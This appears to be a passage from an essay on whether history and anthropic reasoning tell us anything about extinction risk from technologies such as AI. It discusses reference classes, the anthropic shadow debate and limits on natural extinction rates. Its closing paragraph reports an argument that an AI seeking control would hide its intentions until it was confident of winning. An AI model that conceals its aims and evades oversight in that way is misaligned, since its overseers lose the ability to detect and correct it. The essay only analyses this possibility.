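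Pessimists prefer the last class. Bostrom suggests that the technological superiority of *Homo sapiens* probably helped drive the Neanderthals and the Denisovans, another group of ancient humans, to extinction. He also describes European ships and weapons as something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Pessimists argue that we should expect the same if AI becomes more capable than we are.

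This class also has problems. Both ancient groups interbred with our ancestors, and many people alive today carry some of their DNA. The indigenous peoples suffered terribly, but their descendants are still alive, including in Tasmania. A wider class gives a much lower figure. Humans are more capable than every other mammal, yet fewer than 2 in 100 known mammal species have died out since 1500. The situations also differ because Neanderthals did not design *Homo sapiens*, whereas people build AI systems and at least try to decide what those systems will do, even if they may not succeed.

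A broad reference class has many examples, but most are irrelevant. Narrowing it usually brings the examples closer to the new case but leaves fewer of them. To choose a class well, we need to know what causes the outcome. A doctor puts pregnant patients in a separate class because she knows that some drugs reach the child, not because the separate class has better statistics. For AI, we would need to know whether it could kill everyone, how, and what could stop it. The two sides disagree about these questions, so neither can settle the matter by pointing to a reference class.

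### Narayanan and Kapoor

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no suitable reference class exists. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they call extinction from AI "an event like no other". People have tried to estimate its probability from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

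Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference is one of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20 percent depending on which past drivers it uses, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to estimate. When it looked as if Greece might leave the eurozone in 2015, no country had ever done so, but a forecaster could still compare it with other broken treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of extinction from AI is far harder to estimate from past events than any of these.

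A forecaster without a reference class can sometimes use a theory instead. For example, astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones that nobody has seen. Researchers can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. No similar theory connects small AI failures with large ones.

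That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a chart of the results.

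We cannot use track records to decide whose estimates of very small risks to trust, because nobody has made enough forecasts to demonstrate skill at telling a 1 percent risk from a one-in-a-million risk. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1 percent, and so hugely exaggerates every very rare danger. To be 95 percent sure that the first would get the better score, we would have to check around a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring method, and around a trillion with another.

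These arguments count against a confident estimate of 0.01 percent as much as against one of 10 percent. The argument from past panics is itself an induction from a reference class, so anyone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning has to give up the claim that history shows the danger is negligible.

They do not treat the two sides equally on policy. They list several reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, such as that worried people tend to take up forecasting. They say the reasons forecasters might underestimate it are less persuasive, and leave them out because, in their view, people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify themselves first. On this basis they want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and they say such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

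A reader asked in the comments how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, let alone harmful, if the probabilities are so unreliable. Their rule about who must justify themselves is a respectable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. A government without a reliable probability still has to decide whether to act, and if it does nothing, it is betting that the danger is small.

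They may also go too far in saying that the comparisons teach us nothing, since by their own account reference classes get worse by degrees. The history of technology is a poor guide to what an extinction-capable AI would do, because it contains at most a couple of similar cases. It is a better guide to how often a new technology is capable of causing extinction, and on that question it favours the optimist until somebody produces a good argument about AI in particular.

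Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk from AI is negligible. The same reader asked whether such policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Testing AI systems thoroughly before release might meet both conditions. A permanent ban on AI research would fail the first condition, and doing nothing would fail the second.

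## Deciding whether to correct for the fact that only survivors look back

No technology has killed everyone, but if one had, nobody would be here to look back. Anyone who examines the record will therefore find no human extinction in it, however dangerous technology is. So perhaps the record optimists cite is no evidence at all that technology is safe.

Some catastrophes could never appear in people's own history, because they would have left nobody to look. Researchers call these catastrophes the anthropic shadow. ("Anthropic" comes from the Greek word for a human being and here doesn't refer to the AI company.) The shadow is an observation selection effect, which means that the conditions we need in order to exist limit what we can observe. Everyone in this debate accepts that such catastrophes would be invisible to us, but they disagree about whether we should raise our estimates of risk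 to compensate.

Correcting for survivorship could change the estimate a great deal. After 3,000 harmless technologies, the rule of succession gives a 0.03 percent probability that the next one causes extinction. If we discarded that record because we could not have seen any other, the probability would return to 1/2, the formula's value before anything has been invented.

### The P and Q model

The astronomer Milan Ćirković first used the standard model of the shadow in a debate about life on other planets. Some astronomers thought that Earth had been exceptionally lucky with its catastrophes, which were frequent enough to clear space for new species but never bad enough to end life. In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, Ćirković (2007) replied that intelligent observers on any planet would find a survivable past, so we cannot tell from our own past whether Earth is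 unusual. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) then applied the model to the risk of human extinction.

It covers one possible catastrophe in one stretch of the past. The catastrophe happens with probability P, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. There are then two ways for us to be here today. Either there was no catastrophe, which has probability 1 − P, or there was one and humanity survived it, which has probability P × Q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that we are here, is

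PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

Ćirković and his co-authors consider a giant volcanic eruption like that of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, which according to one disputed theory left only about 1,000 people alive. They suppose that such an eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in any million years (P = 0.5) and that humanity would have a 10 percent chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1).

Of 1,000 hypothetical planets like ours, 500 have no eruption over a million years. The other 500 have one, and people survive on 50 of them. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and only 50 of these, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The real chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, or 5.5 times as high. Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter and conclude that the actual probability of such an eruption is 5.5 times our initial estimate.

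In general, the ratio is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which rises as the catastrophe gets deadlier. If humanity had only a 1 percent chance of surviving the eruption, the ratio would be 50.5, and it grows without limit as Q approaches 0. Ćirković and colleagues therefore say that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

They apply this to the fear that a particle collider could destroy the world. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays have been striking Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, with far more energy than any collider could produce. If such collisions could set off a collapse of the vacuum, which would destroy everything in its path, one would presumably have done so already. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this should give us no comfort, because anyone able to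 consider the question must live in a place where no collapse has happened yet. They make the same complaint about part of the official safety review of the Large Hadron Collider. (They don't think colliders are dangerous, and they cite a different estimate, by Tegmark and Bostrom, which makes a natural collapse look very rare.)

They also limit their claim in ways that people who repeat it often forget. The shadow is supposed to bias estimates only for poorly understood hazards that could have ended our line of ancestors, and only where the estimates come mainly from Earth's own history. Astronomers can count nearby asteroids with telescopes and watch stars explode in other galaxies, and neither method depends on Earth having escaped disaster. The paper is mostly about natural disasters, and it warns that deep history rarely provides much evidence about man-made ones.

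### The crater plot

Ćirković and colleagues also looked for signs of the shadow by plotting the size of each impact crater in a database against its age. A giant impact in the last few million years would have prevented us from existing, so no crater should be both very large and very recent, while older ones could be larger. They think the plot shows roughly this pattern. The one clear exception they note is Chicxulub in Mexico, from the impact that probably wiped out the dinosaurs about 65 million years ago.

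But the pattern depends on very few craters. Apart from Chicxulub, only two known craters are in the largest class, Vredefort in South Africa and Sudbury in Canada, and both are roughly 2 billion years old. If three giant impacts happened at random times in the roughly 2.4 billion years the database covers, at least two would fall in the older half 50 percent of the time. Chance is therefore enough to explain the plot. The largest craters since Chicxulub seem to get smaller towards the present, but that impression comes mostly from three other craters.

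Even a clear gap in the plot wouldn't have settled the dispute. It would have confirmed that observers find few giant impacts in their recent past, but that follows from the model and nobody denies it. Whether those observers should expect more giant impacts than their record suggests is a separate question that counting craters can't answer.

### Fishing nets and centenarians

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues against correcting for the fact that only survivors look back. The paper begins with two analogies that make the correction look obviously right.

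Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes, and every fish she catches is longer than six inches. She learns little or nothing from this about whether the pond contains smaller fish, because her net could not have caught them. We could not have found a fatal catastrophe in our past either, so it seems that we learn nothing about how likely one was from the fact that we find none.

Thomas then supposes instead that somebody carefully designed the net to catch every fish in this pond, and that Sarah knows this. The net's big holes are now good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Sarah still could not have caught a small fish, yet she has learned a lot. So whether she could have got different evidence does not alone determine what her evidence shows.

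His other example is about ordinary survivorship bias. David looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and finds that none of them has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence that the diet is good for the heart, because David would presumably have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had instead picked the ten at random when they were young, and all had lived to 100, that would be excellent evidence for the diet, even though the people and their medical histories might be exactly the same.

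People who compile lists of failed panics are like David in the original story, because they went looking for warnings that had failed. It is much less obvious that anybody selected us, since nobody searched through planets for one whose inhabitants had survived and then handed us its history. Thomas thinks we have to work out which version of David's study is the better guide to our situation, though he doesn't claim that either matches it exactly. To do this, he starts with a coin example and changes one thing at a time.

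### Jack, Jill and the barking dog

Suppose Jacob flips a coin repeatedly and it lands heads 40 percent of the time. After 20 flips, this result is about 1.5 times as probable from a coin with a 40 percent chance of heads as from a fair coin. After 400 flips, it is more than 3,000 times as probable. The more often Jacob flips the coin, the more confident he should be that the true chance of heads is close to the frequency he has observed.

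Now Jacob has a dog, Gemma, who barks at heads 90 percent of the time and never at tails. Jacob flips the coin eleven times, gets one head, and hears no barking. He already knows that there was one head, so the probability of silence was 10 percent, whatever the coin's bias. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and Jacob can ignore the silence when he estimates the bias.

Thomas next replaces the coin with a planet, heads with an eruption on Earth, and a bark with a fatal eruption. Jill, who lives safely on Mars, learns from Earth's history that there has been one eruption in eleven periods, and that it was not fatal. She would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so no catastrophe there is in the anthropic shadow for her. She should reason as Jacob did and conclude that the chance of an eruption in each period is probably near 1 in 11, although eleven periods are too few for much precision.

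Jack lives on Earth and, unlike Jill, could not have discovered a fatal eruption in Earth's past. But he and Jill can share nearly all their information, including how eruptions work, how deadly they are, how many there have been, and that Jack and Jill both exist. The only relevant thing they can't share is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill.

That difference would matter only if being Jack rather than Jill were more probable at some eruption rates than at others. At every rate, given what they both know, each of them could be one of exactly two people, and it is natural to treat the two possibilities as equally probable. So learning that he is Jack gives him no further information about eruptions, and he should reach the same estimate as Jill.

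Thomas argues that Jack, like Jill, had to find out that Earth had no fatal eruption, though somebody might object that Jack could be certain of it without looking. They both know it because they have learned that somebody of Jack's generation is alive on Earth. Before Jack learned anything about himself, for all he knew, he could have been Jill.

The same reasoning applies when every eruption is fatal. After a long history with no eruptions, Jack should believe that the chance of one is close to zero, just as he would believe that a coin hardly ever lands heads after seeing 1,000 tails in a row. An estimate of exactly zero would probably be too low, but that is true of any event that has never happened, including rain in a place where nobody has ever seen it. The rule of succession already allows for this by giving heads a probability of 1/1,002 after 1,000 tails.

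### Why the factor of 5.5 is misleading

The formula in the P and Q model is correct, so Thomas has to explain why the correction does not follow from it. He separates two claims about Jack, which look contradictory when we put in the numbers from the eruption example:

If Jack knows that the chance of an eruption is 1/2, he should expect to find eruptions in only about 1/11 of past periods.

(b) If Jack finds eruptions in 1/11 of past periods, he should conclude that the chance of an eruption is about 1/11.

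They are compatible because in (a) Jack predicts the record from a known chance, while in (b) he estimates the chance from a known record. To see this by counting, suppose Earth's history runs 2 million times, for eleven periods each. In half of the runs, the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2, and in the other half it is 1/11. As before, people survive an eruption 10 percent of the time.

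| | Chance of eruption 1/2 | Chance of eruption 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Histories at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People still alive after eleven periods | 1,393 | 391,035 |
| People still alive, and exactly one eruption | 537 | 38,554 |

Claim (a) is about the middle column, where the 1,393 dangerous histories with survivors have on average one eruption in eleven periods. A 1/2 chance would normally produce five or six. Claim (b) is about the bottom row, where people look back on exactly one eruption. Only 537 of those 39,091 histories, or 1.4 percent, are dangerous, so somebody who saw one eruption in eleven periods and multiplied that count by 5.5 would nearly always be wrong.

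The table also shows the three steps of Thomas's argument:

1. Survival is itself evidence that the rate is low. People are about 281 times as likely to be alive after eleven periods if the chance of an eruption is 1/11.
2. Given survival, the observed frequency points to a higher rate. Among histories with survivors, exactly one eruption occurs in 39 percent of the dangerous ones and in 10 percent of the safer ones, which favours the dangerous ones by a factor of about 3.9.
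3. The two effects cancel. Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives about 72, and one head in eleven flips is also about 72 times as probable from a coin with a 1/11 chance of heads as from a fair one, with no dog in the room.

Thomas reads Ćirković and colleagues as considering only the second step, although he admits their exact position is unclear to him. He calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect, the kind of error someone makes when they hear a smoke alarm and forget how rare fires are. He also extends the objection to two other estimates that try to correct for the shadow, by Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) and by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019).

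Toby Crisford made much the same point two years earlier in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022). He imagines a planet where catastrophes never kill anyone but sometimes turn the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky have probably had fewer catastrophes than average for their planet's true rate. But they don't need to adjust their estimate upwards, because a blue sky is also more probable if catastrophes are rare. Once they have counted the catastrophes in their past, the colour of the sky gives them no further information about the rate.

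### Is our own existence surprising?

A defender of the shadow can object that people could have seen a green sky, but nobody can observe their own non-existence. On this view, we should treat our being alive as certain and learn nothing from it. That would remove the first step of the argument and leave only the effect that points to a higher rate.

Crisford tests this view with a game of Russian roulette. There are two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If surviving gave you no evidence about which gun you had, you should not mind switching before the next round. But a player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because switching guarantees one shot with the dangerous gun. Jonas Moss at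 first disagreed in the comments, but came to think that treating existence as certain was incoherent here, though he remained uneasy about pretending that we could have observed our own absence.

The game shows that survivors can learn from surviving, but it doesn't give a general rule for reasoning about one's own existence. Philosophers have proposed two main rules. One, the self-sampling assumption, is to reason as if you were a random member of all observers who ever actually exist. The other, the self-indication assumption, is to reason as if you were a random member of all observers who might have existed, which gives more weight to possible worlds with more observers.

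The rules can give very different answers. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (Taylor, 2023) considers two equally probable futures, one with 1 billion people in total and one with 1 trillion. Suppose you learn that you are among the first billion. Under self-sampling, your particular place in the order of births is 1,000 times as probable in the smaller world, so the odds become 1,000 to 1 that humanity ends early, which is known as the doomsday argument. Under self-indication, the trillion-person world starts with 1,000 times the weight, so the two effects cancel and the odds stay even.

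If the anthropic shadow were a sound idea, we would expect at least one of the rules to support it. A commenter called Trammell checked this with a small example in the discussion under Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post with the same title as Thomas's paper. In the example, the annual risk of extinction is either 1/2 or 1/10, and the two start out equally probable. The world lasts at most two years, with one observer in each year. You find yourself in year 2. How probable is it that the annual risk is 1/2?

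An ordinary calculation with Bayes' rule ignores the puzzle about observers. The world survives year 1 with probability 1/2 under the higher risk and 9/10 under the lower one. The probability of the higher risk is therefore

(1/2)/(1/2 + 9/10) = 5/14, or about 36 percent.

Under self-sampling, we first pick a possible history and then pick one of its observers at random. With the higher risk, the world reaches year 2 half the time, and half of the observers in that history live in year 2, so the probability of being in year 2 is 1/4. With the lower risk, that probability is 9/10 × 1/2, or 9/20. The odds of the higher risk against the lower are therefore 5 to 9, so the probability of the higher risk is again 5/14.

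Self-indication counts histories with two observers double. If you know it is year 2, this doubles the weight of both surviving histories, so the odds between them are still 5 to 9 and the higher risk still has a probability of 5/14, as it does under self-sampling. The two rules disagree before you know which year it is. Self-sampling gives the higher risk a probability of 1/2, and self-indication gives it 15/34, or 44 percent, because a riskier world has fewer observers on average.

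If the shadow cancelled the evidence from survival, the answer would have stayed at 1/2. Neither rule gives that result.

Taylor had found the same agreement in an example about the Cold War. Suppose the Cold War had either a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, that both were equally probable beforehand, and that if humanity survives, as many people live after it as before it. Under both rules, someone living afterwards should put the odds at 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk. Survival is therefore evidence about the risk, although people sometimes say it proves nothing because we would not be here to discuss it otherwise. Taylor had expected self-sampling to support the shadow when there is only one inhabited planet, but changed her mind after doing the calculation.

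### The remaining disagreement

The rules agree in these examples because every possible world in which you exist has the same number of observers. When that number can vary, self-sampling brings back some of the doomsday argument.

In a version of Trammell's example where the world can last three years, a person in year 2 still does not know whether there will be a year 3. Self-sampling favours worlds that end sooner, because being in year 2 is more likely there. It gives the higher risk a probability of 40 percent. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, showed that adding a second planet with the same unknown risk has a similar effect. The next table extends his calculation to a very large number of planets.

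| Set-up | Probability of the higher risk under self-sampling, in year 2 |
|---|---|
| One planet, at most two years | 36% |
| One planet, at most three years | 40% |
| Two planets, at most two years | 39% |
| Very many planets, at most two years | 41% |
| Very many planets, but only people in year 2 count as observers | 50% |

Under self-indication, the answer is 36 percent in every row. Self-sampling also gives less than 50 percent in the first four rows, so survival is reassuring under either rule, though slightly less so under self-sampling. The gap between the rules also disappears if each planet has its own separate risk, or if the universe contains a large enough population unaffected by eruptions.

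The shadow has its full effect only in the last row. That result requires two assumptions, which Crisford identified in 2022. The first is that there are a great many inhabited planets, so somebody somewhere is nearly certain to reach year 2. The second is that you should regard yourself as a random member only of the people who live at the same stage of history as you. Everyone in that group has survived by definition, so you learn nothing from being one of them. This makes our case much more like David's original search for people who were already 100.

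The many planets may well be real, but the restriction on who counts is much harder to defend. "Reference class" usually means the past cases with which we compare a new one, but philosophers also use it for the group of observers from which you treat yourself as a random pick. Here that group would have to change over time, so that people in year 1 count only each other, and people in year 2 do the same. Finnveden thinks this would produce something that deserves to be called an anthropic shadow, but he calls it a wild choice and found no argument for it in the paper by Ćirković and colleagues.

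The meaning of "the same stage" is also unclear outside a toy example. Crisford asks whether our class should contain all observers who live 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, or 3.7 billion years after life began there, or 100,000 years after their species learned to speak. Each choice would give a different class, and we can't tell from the evidence which to use.

Bostrom, one of the inventors of the anthropic shadow, had already proposed a test for this kind of reasoning in *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Crisford quotes him as saying that a conclusion is scientifically respectable only if it stays roughly the same when we choose a different reference class. Bostrom used this test to reject the doomsday argument, which needs a very inclusive class. The anthropic shadow appears to fail the test too, because it needs a very exclusive class.

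Readers may also disagree with Thomas. When he compares Jill with Jacob, he assumes that someone who knows the chance of an event should expect it with exactly that probability, even if the event affects how many people will ever live, as a fatal eruption does and a coin toss normally doesn't. Someone who first imagines not knowing which person she is, and then finds out, may end up with a different probability for the eruption. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chances shouldn't depend on such a strange thought experiment, but he expects this to be controversial. Readers who reject his assumption will probably end up with one of the figures in the table between 36 and 41 percent, a much smaller change than a factor of 5.5.

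In a later preprint, *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) also questions whether observers need special treatment. Burock argues that the reasoning applies to any set of things that somebody might have selected, and that calling the problem "anthropic" leads people to bypass established methods of probability. This supports Thomas's general approach, though by a different argument.

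### What changes for technology

Thomas has the better argument, so the estimates based on the record of technologies need no correction for the fact that only survivors can read it. The class of failed prophecies of doom needs no correction either. Nobody could have recorded a correct prophecy of extinction, but if such prophecies were often right, we would probably not be here to count 200 wrong ones.

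The shadow wouldn't affect most of the record in any case. We believe that zips and bicycles are harmless because we know how they work and can see that nobody could use them to kill everyone, not merely because we have survived them. So our estimate of c, the share of technologies that could cause extinction, rests largely on evidence that the shadow can't affect.

The anthropic shadow could distort only r, the probability that an extinction-capable technology does kill everyone. Whether to correct for it matters less than one might expect, because we have so few cases. If nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens both count and we have survived both so far, the rule of succession gives an expected r of 1/4, compared with 1/2 if we ignore our survival. Someone who started with a firmly held estimate of 1 percent would lower it to 1/102 by counting survival as evidence, or keep it at 1/100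 by ignoring it.

The shadow also hides only complete extinctions. Taylor credits Michael Vassar with the point that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who would rebuild and have descendants. If nuclear wars were very likely, most people would therefore live after one and find traces of it. We find no such traces from before 1945, and nuclear weapons have destroyed only two cities since. The same reasoning applies to any technology that could kill a billion people without killing everyone. Survivors would have recorded such a disaster, so its absence from history is ordinary evidence that it was unlikely, whichever view of the shadow is right.

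Even if we reject the correction, the record is still short. Thomas's conclusion that the true rate is close to the observed rate holds when there are many periods to observe. With only two extinction-capable technologies, or one Cold War, the observed rate of zero is a very rough guide to the true rate. Taylor's odds of 90 to 1 came from comparing a 99 percent risk with a 10 percent risk. If we instead compare a 10 percent risk with a 1 percent risk, humanity survives with probability 0.90 or 0.99, and the odds move from even to only 1.1 to 1. Surviving the Cold War is strong evidence against the view that extinction was nearly certain, but it hardly helps us decide whether the risk was 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

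## Using humanity's long survival as evidence about new technologies

Humanity's long survival teaches us very little about the danger from machines, though it is excellent evidence about the danger from volcanic eruptions. An optimist might still appeal to it because it is a much longer record than the history of invention. Humanity is at least 200,000 years old, while the nuclear age is only about eighty. On this view, a species that has survived ice ages, plagues and eruptions will probably survive its own machines as well.

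### A ceiling on natural risk

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of our species to limit the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including causes nobody has thought of. They assumed that the risk stays the same from year to year, which roughly fits the fossil record of many other groups of animals. If the annual risk is μ, the probability of surviving for t years is

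e^(−μt).

Fossils from Ethiopia put t at about 200,000. With an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, a species has only about a one in a million chance of lasting that long. With a tiny risk, it is almost certain to. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore treat 1 in 14,000 as a ceiling that the true risk almost certainly does not exceed. If we accept weaker evidence, a ratio of ten to one instead of a million to one, the ceiling drops to 1 in 87,000. Starting from older fossils lowers it further:

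| Start of the record | Length in years | Ceiling at a million to one | Ceiling at ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Modern humans in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

(These ratios are likelihood ratios, so somebody who started out convinced that the risk was enormous could still disagree.)

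Estimates from other species are similar. Even a high estimate for mammals gives each species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year (1.8 extinctions per million species-years). Human-like species typically lasted between 600,000 and a million years.

### Correcting for observers, and why it changes nothing

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried about survivorship bias. A species may need a long time to develop the ability to date fossils. If so, any member who studies the species' past will find that it has survived for a long time, even if the risk of extinction was high. They therefore added to the model the moment when humans become able to study their own record, and recalculated the upper limit on the extinction rate given that this moment came before extinction.

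If a species can produce scientists at any time with a constant probability, the correction is small. It raises the strictest upper limit on the extinction rate by a factor of about 1.2 at most, and the looser limits by a factor of less than 2. Suppose that species like ours usually died out after 1,000 years. The few that produced scientists would have had to do so unusually fast, and those scientists would find that their species had existed for about 1,000 years, whereas ours has existed for much longer.

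The correction becomes large only if scientists cannot appear until humanity has existed for some fixed time, such as 200,000 years. Every scientist would then see a history of human survival at least that long, however high the risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed minimum implausible, noting that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

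Turchin and two anonymous co-authors object that the relevant observers are people who can understand this problem, and that such people have existed for only about fifty years. By that definition there were no early observers, so the reply fails.

We don't have to settle who counts as an observer. Thomas, who argues that survivors may treat their survival as evidence, points out that the corrected calculation takes it for granted that humanity lasted long enough to produce scientists. We learned that from fossils and history, and it is more probable if the risk is low. Our full evidence is that humanity has survived until now and that scientists have appeared by now. The probability of both is

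P(scientists have appeared by now, if humanity has survived) × e^(−μt).

The first factor is the same for every value of μ, so it cancels when we compare one risk with another, and the ceiling remains 1 in 14,000.

This holds even for the rigid timetable. Suppose a billion species face an annual extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, another billion face a risk of 1 in a million, and scientists always take 200,000 years to appear. About 2 species in the first group survive that long, compared with about 819 million in the second. Scientists in both groups find that their species has a long past, but a scientist who doesn't know which group she belongs to should be very confident that it is the safer one.

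### Catastrophes that destroy planets

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, asked how often cosmic events sterilise planets. They didn't trust Earth's survival as evidence, so they used the date of its formation. If such catastrophes were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction reached them. Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They combined this date with a model of when habitable planets form and concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that these catastrophes strike any given place less than about once in a billion years.

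Thomas makes the same objection to Tegmark and Bostrom's method. At 95 percent confidence, their method gives an average of at least 2.5 billion years between catastrophes, while simply counting the 13.7 billion years that our part of the universe has survived gives at least 4.5 billion. Their precaution against false comfort therefore somewhat overstated the danger.

Tegmark and Bostrom also used evidence that doesn't depend on our survival. None of the other planets in the solar system has turned into a black hole or a lump of exotic matter in 4.6 billion years, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. The collapse of the vacuum is the only disaster they considered that this evidence can't address, because it would spread at the speed of light and kill us as soon as we could see it.

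### Why the ceilings leave out new technology

Tegmark and Bostrom's result does cover one technology, the particle collider. A report on a collider at Brookhaven suggested that nature produces the relevant kinds of collision at least 1,000 times as often as such machines do. If so, the risk from colliders is below 1 in a trillion a year. This reasoning works only if the natural collisions are equivalent. Turchin repeats the physicist Adrian Kent's concern that whatever a cosmic ray produces keeps moving at nearly the speed of light, while a collider's products may be almost at rest and have more time to do damage.

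Most dangerous technologies have no natural counterpart. For example, no natural process resembles a nuclear arsenal on alert or a computer system that plans and acts. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude nuclear war and engineered microbes from their result, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply theirs only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history.

The ceiling on natural extinction risk is still useful for hazards that are partly natural, though not for AI, which has no natural component. Air travel, for example, can spread a natural disease that would once have died out locally. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the risk of extinction from such a disease above 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have increased that risk by a factor of at least 14.

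They suspect that man-made risks are larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. If 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars would kill everyone, the risk of extinction in that year alone was more than four times their strictest ceiling on natural risk. Both inputs are guesses, so the calculation is only an illustration.

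Part of humanity's long survival record is still relevant to new technologies. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 paper, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across a very wide range of environments. Our ancestors survived cold, hunger and isolation in many of those environments, which is some evidence that a few people would survive a nuclear winter. It is much weaker evidence that anyone would survive a danger that could search for survivors.

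### Two centuries and two thousand

Suppose one person thinks industrial technology carries a 30 percent risk of extinction per century, and another thinks the risk is 1 percent. Humanity has survived about two industrial centuries. The probability of that is 0.7², or 49 percent, on the first view and 0.99², or 98 percent, on the second. Survival is twice as likely on the second view, so someone who started at even odds between the two should now favour the lower risk by only 2 to 1.

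A longer record would make a huge difference:

| Centuries survived | Probability if the risk is 30% per century | If it is 1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 98% | 99.98% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 2,000 | Less than 1 in 10^300 | 2 in a billion | 82% |

Twenty centuries of survival would favour a 1 percent risk of extinction per century over a 30 percent risk by about 1,000 to 1. Two thousand centuries of survival, the age of our species, would rule out both.

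The optimist can't use the bottom row for industrial technology, because nearly all of those centuries came before it existed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that their model also works if the risk changes over time, but the ceiling then applies to the average risk. One century with a 30 percent risk of extinction adds only about 1 in 560,000 to the average annual risk over 200,000 years, so humanity's long survival doesn't rule out a very high risk today.

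Counting even two centuries of survival overstates the evidence, because a steam engine could not have killed everyone. If we count from the atomic bomb in 1945, survival favours the lower risk by about 1.3 to 1. If we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the ratio is about 1.01 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

These ratios are weak because the record is short and the hazard keeps changing, not because only survivors can calculate them.

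### What partial disasters would show

We can get more out of a short record by also counting disasters that fell short of extinction, since survivors would have recorded them.

Call a disaster "great" if it kills at least a tenth of humanity, and suppose that one in ten great disasters leaves no survivors. A 30 percent risk of extinction per century then implies between three and four great disasters per century, and a 1 percent risk implies about one per thousand years. The last two centuries have had none (the Second World War killed about 3 percent of the world's population). The probability of two centuries without a great disaster is 0.08 percent at the higher risk and 82 percent at the lower one. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1,000, compared with about 2 when the only evidence is that humanity survived.

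This is an optimist's best use of recent history, but its strength depends on how often great disasters leave survivors. The ratio would be only 4 if half of them killed everyone, and it would fall back to 2 if all of them did, because there would be no disasters with survivors to look for.

Our species' survival of huge volcanic eruptions was probably not a fluke. By one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen about every 17,000 years, so we have probably lived through a dozen. If the largest of these, Toba, had nearly killed everyone, we would expect other large animals to have suffered too. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that most great apes show no collapse in numbers around that time, with eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans as possible exceptions, and that people in South Africa thrived through it.

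People disagree about whether dangerous AI would give warning before a catastrophe. If AI systems fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, as turbojets did, we will have partial disasters to learn from. But some people who fear extinction argue that an AI system seeking control would avoid doing anything alarming until it was confident of winning, in which case the absence of earlier disasters would be little comfort. Humanity's survival is also evidence only about the technologies people have already used, at the strength they have had so far.

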